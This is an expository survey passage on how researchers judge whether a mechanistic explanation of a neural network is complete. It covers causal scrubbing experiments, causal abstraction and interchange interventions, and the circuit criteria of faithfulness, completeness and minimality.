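# Standards for when a mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behavior is complete

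## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behavior is a claim about which parts of the network produce the behavior and what each part computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, have published many such explanations but have not agreed on a test for when one is complete. Because a network learns its internal procedures in training, no designer's blueprint exists to check an explanation against, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, which makes it hard to compare results or measure progress.

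Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. If validation fails, the researcher goes back and improves the decomposition or the description. The standards compared below are all proposals for how to validate a description.

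### The network as a graph

Most of the explanations at issue concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at a single position. Each of these parts adds its output to the stream. Leaving out normalization steps, layer $\ell$ computes

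$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is itself a sum over the heads in that layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedded input plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers can therefore represent the model as a computational graph, whose nodes are computations and whose edges are the values passing between them. The input to a late head is a sum with one term for each earlier part, so a researcher can draw a separate edge for each term and alter that term alone. Researchers can also choose the size of the nodes, which can be whole layers, single heads, single neurons, or something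 smaller.

A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes and edges that someone claims carries out a behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example, a circuit for how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model favors "Mary" over "John" in 99.3% of such cases. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and the core of the account is a three-step procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". The later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. The explanation is therefore a list of parts and a job for each, and either could be wrong.

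A mechanistic explanation also covers only the components that researchers chose to include. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLP layers running, although the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. Whether a circuit is complete therefore depends on the graph used to define it.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

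Neurons and attention heads are convenient nodes, but they often respond to several things that look unrelated to a human. Many researchers therefore use features instead, which are directions or units of activity that they take to stand for one concept each.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes feature strengths $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. In the standard version, training minimizes

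$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

so the SAE pays for reconstruction error and also for feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than $h$ has dimensions, and only a few of them are active on any one input. The reconstruction is never exact, which matters a good deal once someone puts $\hat h$ back into the model in place of $h$.

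An SAE describes an activation at one place in the network, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder addresses this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, also through a few active features, so that it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

### Real explanations and plausible stories

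For the sentence about Mary and John, the rules "output the first name in the sentence" and "drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left" both give the right answer. A second sentence with the two names in the other order would distinguish these rules. A third rule, "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", agrees with the drop-the-duplicate rule on every sentence Wang and colleagues used, so the model's answers to those sentences cannot show which of these two rules it follows.

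A correct mechanistic explanation and a merely plausible one can both fit the observed examples, but only the correct one identifies what the model uses to produce its answers. Researchers can distinguish them by testing inputs for which the two explanations predict different outputs, or by altering parts of the model that only one explanation includes.

A wrong explanation can be convincing, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They used a common method for interpreting neurons, which is to run the model on a large set of sentences and see what the ones that activate a given neuron most strongly have in common. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears.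 These results alone would suggest that the neuron responds to song titles. But in Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and opened with a date, and in novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets.

Neuron 221 was typical of the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, which showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list was real or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. More troublingly, both also found a pattern in 82% of the lists built from random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues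 explain this mostly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences sit close together within it, so the far end of almost any direction tends to hold a cluster of similar sentences.

The case has limits as evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their readings on other datasets but never intervened on the neurons, and they found some directions that tracked the same words across all four datasets. So the method does not always mislead, but it gives no sign of when it does. Sharkey and colleagues note that studying where an attention head attends can often mislead too.

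One response is to collect examples from a wider range of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws each neuron's top examples from at least two datasets within a mixed corpus, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text. Wider sampling helps, but it shows only what a neuron responds to. Testing whether the rest of the model uses that response requires intervening on the neuron.

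### Three ways to remove a part

The standard way to interfere with a model is ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with another value, running the rest of the model as usual, and observing what happens to the output. Three choices of replacement value are common.

- In zero ablation, the researcher sets the part's output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream.
- In mean ablation, the researcher substitutes the part's average output over some reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
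- In resampling ablation, the researcher runs the model on a different input, records the part's output there, and inserts the recorded value.

For the name task, Wang and colleagues computed their means over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. For a head that outputs a name, this mean still carries the information that a name belongs here but does not identify which name. They also used resampling in a technique they call path patching, which inserts the value from another sentence only along chosen edges, for instance from one head straight to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

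A circuit is only part of a model and cannot run by itself, so researchers also use ablation to define its output. "The circuit's output" means the output of the full model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Any score for a circuit therefore depends partly on the choice of ablation, and researchers dispute which choice is right.

### The recovered share

Most of the tests end in a number that says how much of the model's performance remains. Performance usually means loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A raw loss is hard to interpret without context, and researchers therefore rescale it:

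$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{baseline loss} - \text{tested loss}}{\text{baseline loss} - \text{model loss}}.$$

The tested loss is the loss of the system being tested, such as a circuit or a model that uses SAE reconstructions instead of its original activations. The score is 100% if this system performs as well as the intact model and 0% if it performs no better than the baseline. The same formula works for other measures of performance, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

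The baseline has a large effect on the result. Say the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the tested system a loss of 3.7. The recovered share is 6.3/7, or 90%, with a baseline loss of 10, but only 1.3/2, or 65%, with a baseline loss of 5. To reach 90% with the lower baseline, the tested system would need a loss of 3.2.

It is easier to see what is going on from the share that is missing:

$$1 - \text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{tested loss} - \text{model loss}}{\text{baseline loss} - \text{model loss}}.$$

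The numerator is 0.7 in both cases. With natural logarithms, this means the tested system gives the correct token about half the probability the intact model does, on geometric average. The baseline affects only the denominator, so a bad enough baseline will push any explanation's score toward 100% without improving the explanation.

There is no agreed baseline for calculating the recovered share. Barez and colleagues list zero ablation, mean ablation and random noise matched to the layer's statistics as options for the component under study. They also point out that the recovered share can take arbitrary values, falling below zero when the tested system does worse than the baseline and exceeding 100% when it does better than the model it is meant to explain. A recovered share is therefore not very informative without a stated baseline.

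### The word "completeness" and the rival standards

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) informally calls a circuit complete if it includes every component that the model uses for the behavior. The term also has at least three technical senses. The first is completeness under knockouts, Wang and colleagues' criterion that the circuit and the model behave alike when a researcher removes the same parts from both. The second is based on the circuit-removal test, in which a researcher ablates the circuit itself and measures how much of the behavior the rest of the model still produces. The third, used by Barez and colleagues, is the share of the behavior that an explanation accounts for.

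The senses of "completeness" also differ on whether a high or low score is good. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) both use the word for a circuit-removal test. In the latter, a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, which would be total failure in Barez and colleagues' sense. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with the concept but uses the circuit-removal test for its own measurements. From here on, this report states which sense it means whenever "completeness" refers to a score.

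The standards to compare are these:

- In causal scrubbing, a researcher swaps, all at once, every activation that the hypothesis says can be swapped, and measures what performance remains.
- The circuit metrics cover whether the circuit alone matches the intact model (faithfulness), whether the two stay alike when both lose the same parts (completeness under knockouts), and whether the circuit contains any part it could do without (minimality).
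- For a replacement model, which is the original network with some parts exchanged for more interpretable substitutes such as transcoders, the measure is how much of the original performance it recovers.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to state an explanation together with what it leaves unexplained, and a related standard requires that the explanation help to prove something about the network's performance.
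- The practical standard is whether people who have the explanation can predict the network's behavior on new inputs, or change that behavior, better than people who lack it.

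## Causal scrubbing as a test of the whole hypothesis

Any claim about how a network works implies that some changes inside it should not affect its output. Suppose a researcher believes that an attention head carries only one fact, whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. When that number is greater than 3, replacing the head's activation with its activation on another such input should not change the output. If the researcher believes that an MLP layer is irrelevant, replacing its activation with its activation on any other input should not change the output either. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) judges an explanation by how much of the model's performance remains when all the replacements the explanation permits are made together.

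### The case for making every swap at once

Before causal scrubbing, researchers usually designed new checks for each explanation, and judging the result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the network. In causal scrubbing, the swaps follow mechanically from the hypothesis, so two people who test the same hypothesis run the same experiment, apart from random sampling. A researcher can also revise a hypothesis and see how the score changes.

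Causal scrubbing can also test claims that simpler ablations miss. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work, that ablations tend to show which components matter but not what information each one processes. If performance falls when a researcher deletes a head, many accounts of what the head does could explain the drop. Swapping the head's activation only between inputs that agree on some fact tests whether the rest of the model needs only that fact from the head.

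The main argument is that the swaps should be made together, because testing one part of an explanation at a time leaves the rest of the model intact, and the rest can make up for what the explanation leaves out. In one of the experiments below, the model kept 90%, 79% and 51% of its performance when researchers tested three parts of a hypothesis separately, but only 35% when they tested them together. One of the method's developers later considered whether a simpler method would have been enough, and concluded that scoring a whole explanation with a single number requires making every intervention at the same time.

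### Writing a hypothesis down

Causal scrubbing needs a more formal hypothesis than "these heads copy the name". The quantity to explain is an average, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$, where $D$ is a dataset and $f(x)$ is usually the model's loss on the example $x$, which includes the correct label. A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the model and its loss. Researchers can rewrite the model in any form they like, provided that $G$ gives the same output as $f$ on every input.
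- $I$ is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
- $c$ is the correspondence, which assigns each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Wherever an edge joins two nodes of $I$, an edge must also join their counterparts in $G$.

Rewriting allows finer claims than the original architecture does. Say a researcher thinks that a simple function $g$ captures what matters in the output of an MLP layer. The researcher can write the layer as

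$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x) + \big(\mathrm{MLP}(x) - g(x)\big)$$

and treat the bracketed remainder as irrelevant. The model computes exactly what it did before, but the remainder now has its own node, which the researcher can swap separately.

The correspondence implies that if a node of $I$ has the same value on two inputs, the activations of its counterpart in $G$ are interchangeable between them, though it doesn't specify how to translate a value such as "yes" into a vector of activations. Scrubbing tests this interchangeability. According to the hypothesis, nodes of $G$ with no counterpart in $I$ are unimportant, so their activations are interchangeable between any two inputs.

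### The algorithm step by step

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and node C are assumed to be irrelevant.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". The activation of A is interchangeable between them, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The activation of B is not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The activation of D is interchangeable, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 among its first two.

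The algorithm combines such swaps, working backward from the output. The inputs in steps 3 and 4 are made up for illustration.

1. Choose a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For D, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Say the draw gives (8, 0, 4).
3. D needs values from A, B and C. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, say (1, 3, 6). For C, draw any input.
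4. A receives all three numbers, though only the first should matter. Keep the 9 and take the other two from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 3.
5. Compute A and B from these numbers, compute D from A, B and C, and score the result against the label from step 1.

The reference input had a 6 in second place, but B ends up with an activation for a small number. The hypothesis permits this because the output should depend only on whether at least one number is large. By the end, the model is running on parts of different inputs, and its answer should still be "true". Averaging the loss over many runs gives the scrubbed expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$, which should be close to $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$ if the hypothesis is accurate.

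The method has two more conventions. First, all the unimportant inputs to a given node come from the same random example, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher drew a layer as one node or several. Second, scrubbing replaces activations with resampled ones, never with zeros or means, on the grounds that a resampled activation keeps its usual distribution and loses only its connection to the current input.

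There is a precise sense in which the algorithm makes every permitted swap. Imagine a separate copy of the input for each path through the graph. Chan and colleagues prove that the algorithm's distribution over these copies has the highest possible entropy, or randomness, subject to one constraint: each node of the interpretation must receive the same joint distribution of values as it would on ordinary data. The key step concerns a single node with inputs $x$ and output $y$, where $z$ stands for the values on the other branches. Because $y$ is a function of $x$,

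$$H(x,z) = H(x) + H(y,z) - H(y) - \mathrm{MI}(x; z \mid y),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information. The constraint fixes $H(x)$ and $H(y)$, and $H(y,z)$ is already as large as possible from the previous step of the argument. The algorithm draws $x$ independently of $z$ once $y$ is given, which makes the last term zero, its minimum. Scrubbing therefore destroys every correlation that the hypothesis does not require it to keep.

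### A network that checks parentheses

The Redwood team first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two heads each, and on randomly generated strings it has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. The team had already worked out an explanation of the model by hand, and they used scrubbing to test it.

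A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and the nesting depth never goes below zero. In the team's account, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) computes the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then pass on whether the two counts are equal and the string begins with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 passes on whether the depth stays at or above zero at every position.

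The team began with a broad hypothesis that specified what each of these last three heads contributes to the output but not how it gets its information. They then added claims about the earlier steps. Each score comes from 2,000 scrubbed runs.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Three heads, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 checking only for equal counts | 0.52 | 88% |
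| Three heads, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 also checking the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| The 93% version, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so one would expect the score to fall if the added details are slightly wrong. Testing the full hypothesis combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding head 2.1 at different positions. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was "reasonably, but not completely, accurate".

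The 88% for heads 1.0 and 2.0 is less impressive in light of one control. The hypothesis had added the claim that these heads rely on the proportion that head 0.0 computes. Chan and colleagues instead gave them head 0.0's output from a random input, which should have removed that proportion, and the score was still 84%. They regard the difference as significant, but most of the 88% evidently doesn't depend on this claim.

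The 0% baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling which label goes with which of the model's outputs. It corresponds to the hypothesis that nothing in the model is related to the answer, which permits every swap. Chan and colleagues chose it because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. But the model is nearly always confident, so a mismatched label greatly increases the loss, and the baseline loss of 4.30 is far worse than that of a fixed guess made without looking at the string. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced gives a loss of about 0.57. The full hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, so its recovered share would be negative if this fixed guess were the baseline.

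The hypothesis still has some value, because the scrubbed model classifies 82% of strings correctly, against about 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its high loss therefore comes from very confident mistakes. But the 72% is not the share of the network that the team understood. Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an arithmetic aid and "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### Induction in a small language model

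In the second experiment, the team studied induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", the model should predict "ley". The language model they used had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP layers.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in layer 0 marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in layer 1 then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. The team therefore first hypothesized that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and their keys only on the previous-token head.

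The team tested this on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 there, and feeding the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213. The scores are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they are not comparable with the scores for parentheses. With a baseline of 4.30 here too, ablating the induction heads entirely would have scored about 99%.

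The initial hypothesis recovered 90% of the gap when Chan and colleagues scrubbed only the values, 79% for only the keys and 51% for only the queries. All three together recovered 35%. The team then revised the hypothesis:

- They let every head in layer 0 contribute to the induction heads, though only through its average attention to the current or previous token. This raised the score to 62%.
- They let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, since the induction heads might respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. This raised it to 76%.
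- They stopped scrubbing four layer-0 heads in the queries and keys: the previous-token head and three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. This gave 91%, but left the behavior of those heads unexplained.
- They went back to the 76% version and added, for the queries, that the three copy-seeking heads act as if they attended only to the current token. This gave 86%.

A further revision covered odd behavior of the previous-token head around quotation marks and a few common words, and reached 89%.

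This is the best evidence for the method. The standard account was plausible and each part contained some truth, but it left out most of what the heads contributed, and the team used the scores to find several of the missing pieces. The sequence also shows why the score alone can't rank explanations. The team preferred the version that scored 86% to the one that scored 91% because the first was more specific. At the extreme, a hypothesis that permits no swaps would recover 100% and explain nothing. The team had no formal measure of specificity to weigh against the score.

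### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that a hypothesis can be badly wrong and still score well. In the simplest case, two features agree on every input in the dataset, just as two of the rules for the sentence about Mary and John gave the same answers. Hypotheses that differ only in which of the two features they name permit the same swaps and always get the same score. Features that usually agree are nearly as hard to tell apart. The parenthesis hypothesis that ignored the first parenthesis scored 88%. Chan and colleagues remark that this score alone would not have shown that anything was missing, and they found the improvement because they already suspected it.

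A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out parts that work against the behavior. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3 and other components add 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the induction head seems to account for everything, even though it omits two mechanisms. The circuit for the name task includes inhibitory heads of this kind, called "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's logit. Chan and colleagues don't expect the errors to cancel exactly very often. They think the problem is less likely when the measure is loss on the kind of data the model trained on, since training would tend to remove parts that only do harm.

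Some swaps improve performance by reducing noise. Suppose a model's output contains an unwanted term $2cd\,x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher may rewrite this as $cd\,x_1x_2 + cd\,x_1x_2$, which is equivalent as long as both halves use the same input. But if the hypothesis lets the algorithm draw the two halves from different inputs, the errors partly cancel and the variance falls from $4c^2d^2$ to $2c^2d^2$. The scrubbed model is then less noisy than the real one, and the gain can hide a loss elsewhere.

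In the parenthesis experiment, one hypothesis about head 2.1 scored 77%. Chan and colleagues made it more specific by splitting the head's input into separate terms, and the score rose to 81% with two terms and 84% with four. The score rose because the input sometimes carried a misleading sign that the string was unbalanced, and drawing the terms from different strings diluted that sign. They rejected the higher scores as illegitimate.

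A hypothesis can even introduce knowledge that the model lacks. In an artificial example from Chan and colleagues, a model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute. On easy questions the penalty for a wrong guess is small, so it guesses. On hard ones a wrong guess loses 20 points and a right one earns 10, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Suppose the hypothesis is, falsely, that the model's output represents its own guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing may then substitute the output from any easy question on which the model happened to guess 1. If the guesses are evenly split, the substituted output comes from an easy question half the time, and the scrubbed model averages 5 points on hard questions, while the real model gets 0.

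Scrubbing can also reject or fail to test hypotheses for reasons unrelated to their truth. It swaps only between inputs on which a feature has exactly the same value, so a researcher who thinks a part encodes a continuous quantity can't test this directly by swapping between nearly equal values. And if only one text in the dataset has the relevant property, there is no other text to swap it with.

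Finally, causal scrubbing can require a lot of computation, because the algorithm treats every path through the interpretation separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. An interpretation with ten layers of ten nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has ten billion paths. A developer confirmed the problem in reply to a reader's question and said Redwood had made several attempts to fix it.

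### An adversary who adds detail

In the cases of inhibition, noise and smuggled knowledge, the hypothesis scores well because it omits a correlation that would have lowered the score. Redwood Research therefore proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis would change the score most. If no addition changes it much, the original hypothesis probably included everything important.

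One way to combine the two sets of claims is to allow a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition allow it. In the logit example, the adversary would add the inhibitory head, and the predicted total would fall from 10 to 7. In the parentheses example, the adversary would require the algorithm to draw all the terms from the same string, which brings the 84% back to 77%. In the guessing game, the adversary would forbid swaps between easy and hard questions, and the stolen points would disappear.

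The remedy does nothing for features that agree perfectly on the dataset, because adding one to the other does not rule out any swaps. Only new data can separate them. The remedy can also fail because researchers are free to rewrite the model's graph. If an adversary's rewrite is incompatible with the original hypothesis, there is no known way to combine the two. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach, and report that the Alignment Research Center, whose ideas they drew on, had worked on basically the same problem without solving it. They also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, in which case a passing score could always be challenged later.

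### What the percentages mean

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to regard an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With lower scores, he thought researchers had to treat the explanation as partly correct and then work out what a partly correct explanation is good for. He said the existing explanations might be good enough for use in AI safety, or might be "so wrong as to be basically useless". His examples were scores like 20% and 50%, lower than most in the published experiments, but the same difficulty applies to a score of 86%.

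In a later review, Shlegeris still judged the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but described the work's core contribution as negative results. The work had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described, and the same techniques gave mediocre results on the name task. Redwood stopped doing interpretability research a few months after this work, and Shlegeris was glad it did. He had come to think that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models were infeasible, and that researchers should judge their methods by practical tasks instead. Few others adopted the method. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of implementing it and partly to incentives, since it makes explanations look bad.

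Another commenter agreed that low scores had discouraged people but thought the verdict on follow-up work was too harsh. The commenter had scrubbed an existing explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that it held up quite well. But the successes the commenter listed were all on toy or tiny models, which also fits Shlegeris's view.

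The scores may also be low because the test is too strict. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who welcomed the method, worried in a comment on the same post that it sets too high a bar for a legitimate circuit. The parenthesis experiment gives this worry some support. Head 2.1 responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, so one misleading activation can flip the answer. If each of 40 independent draws had a 2% chance of being misleading, about 55% of runs would contain at least one misleading draw. A hypothesis that was right about each position 98% of the time would then look much less accurate than that. Redwood Research admits it was inconsistent, because the method permits only swaps that should have no effect at all, but the team accepted hypotheses that lost some performance.

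Still, a hypothesis with a known omission scored 88% on the same test, and another improved its score by diluting a misleading signal. The test is strict for claims that involve many independent swaps but lenient for claims about features that nearly always occur together. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level, provided that the researcher also checks what caused them.

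### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction, a separate line of work mostly by Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford, also tests explanations by moving activations between inputs. It swaps activations that should differ and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts, whereas causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent and checks that performance stays the same.

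A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum $S_1$, then adds the third. On the input [1, 3, 5] this algorithm has $S_1 = 4$ and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6] it has $S_1 = 9$ and outputs 15. If a researcher runs the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but sets $S_1$ to 9, the output should be 9 + 5, or 14.

The researcher then does the same to the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that the hidden unit $L_3$ holds $S_1$. The researcher records its activation on [4, 5, 6] and inserts it while the network processes [1, 3, 5]. This is called an interchange intervention. An output of 14 is evidence that $L_3$ plays the role of $S_1$, and if the network and algorithm agree under such swaps for all inputs, $S_1$ is a causal abstraction of $L_3$. When agreement is imperfect, researchers report interchange intervention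 accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's under these swaps. A network can give the correct output for every input when no activations are swapped and still score below 100% on this measure, because it computes its answers in a different way from the algorithm.

Causal scrubbing would instead replace the adder's activation of $L_3$ on [1, 3, 5] only with one from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 8], and check that the output remains 9.

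*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) extends the theory to features spread across many neurons. The researcher translates the activations into new variables, makes the interchange on those variables, and translates back. The paper presents the extended theory as a common language for the field, with causal scrubbing, path patching and sparse autoencoders as special cases, and as protection against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The choice of translation needs limits, because a researcher who can choose any translation can make almost any algorithm fit.

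The two methods are closer in practice than the contrast suggests. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, a researcher developing a third approach first said the methods differed in that Geiger's group made only one intervention at a time, but withdrew this because the group's newer papers made several. The researcher thought it plausible that the methods would mostly accept and reject the same hypotheses, but said they definitely disagreed in some cases.

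Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions could disagree about the adder. Suppose another hidden unit, $L_2$, has no effect on the output, and a researcher wrongly proposes that $L_2$ and $L_3$ each hold a copy of $S_1$ and that the network averages the two. Scrubbing would swap $L_2$ between inputs with the same $S_1$, which would not change the output, so the hypothesis would recover 100%. Under an interchange intervention on $L_2$ alone, the hypothesis would predict a change from 9 to 11.5, but the network would still output 9. But a single interchange leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a part that the hypothesis overlooks can keep contributing to the right answer. Scrubbing randomizes that part, and the resulting loss of performance shows that the hypothesis is incomplete.

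## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of a circuit

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher has to say what each part of a network computes. Researchers often have only a circuit, a list of heads or edges that they think produce a behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. It should reproduce the behavior on its own (faithfulness), leave out nothing that contributes to the behavior (completeness) and contain no unnecessary parts (minimality).

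### The case for using all three

If a circuit's list of heads leaves one out, no description of the listed heads can make up for the omission. It therefore makes sense to check the list first, and researchers can do this without agreeing on what any of the parts mean. They need only the list, a set of inputs and a way to ablate parts of the network, so they can also test circuits that an algorithm found and nobody has interpreted yet.

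Each criterion also rules out an easy way of satisfying the others. The full model is perfectly faithful to itself and omits nothing, so without minimality it would count as the best explanation of itself. If a model has two redundant mechanisms, a circuit containing only one of them can match the model's performance with no idle parts, which makes it faithful and minimal but incomplete.

Completeness accounts for redundancy by requiring the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Two systems that reach the same answers by different means will often behave differently once parts are removed. If the circuit and the model still match across many such removals, this is evidence that they share a structure as well as outputs.

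### Definitions and an example with two sub-circuits

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit within it. For a sentence $X$ like the one about Mary and John, let $f(C(X);X)$ be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name when everything outside $C$ is ablated. The average over sentences is

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big].$$

Write $C\setminus K$ for the circuit without the nodes in a set $K$. Wang and colleagues call the removal of such a set a knockout. Their criteria are:

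- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness under knockouts:** whichever set $K$ of the circuit's nodes a researcher removes from both the model and the circuit, their scores stay close. The gap between them, $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$, is called the incompleteness score.
- **Minimality:** for every node $v\in C$, there is some subset $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

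Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that runs two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and combines their results with an OR. Either one is enough to do the task. Suppose that the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. (The numbers are made up.)

If a researcher finds only $C_1$, then $F(C_1)=F(M)=3$, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. But removing $K=C_1$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, the worst possible.

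The circuit $C_1\cup C_2$ fixes this, and it is also minimal. Removing one node $v$ from $C_1$ doesn't change the score, because $C_2$ still works. But if a researcher removes $C_2$ first, removing $v$ as well takes the score from 3 to 0, since $C_1$ needs every one of its nodes to work. The definition of minimality allows a prior knockout $K$ because otherwise every part that has a substitute would count as unnecessary.

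### The circuit for indirect object identification

The name task is known as indirect object identification. In the sentence about Mary and John, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Each of the circuit's 26 heads is active only at certain words, and the circuit covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked with the name. Both routes signal the position of the first "John". These three classes have nine heads in total.

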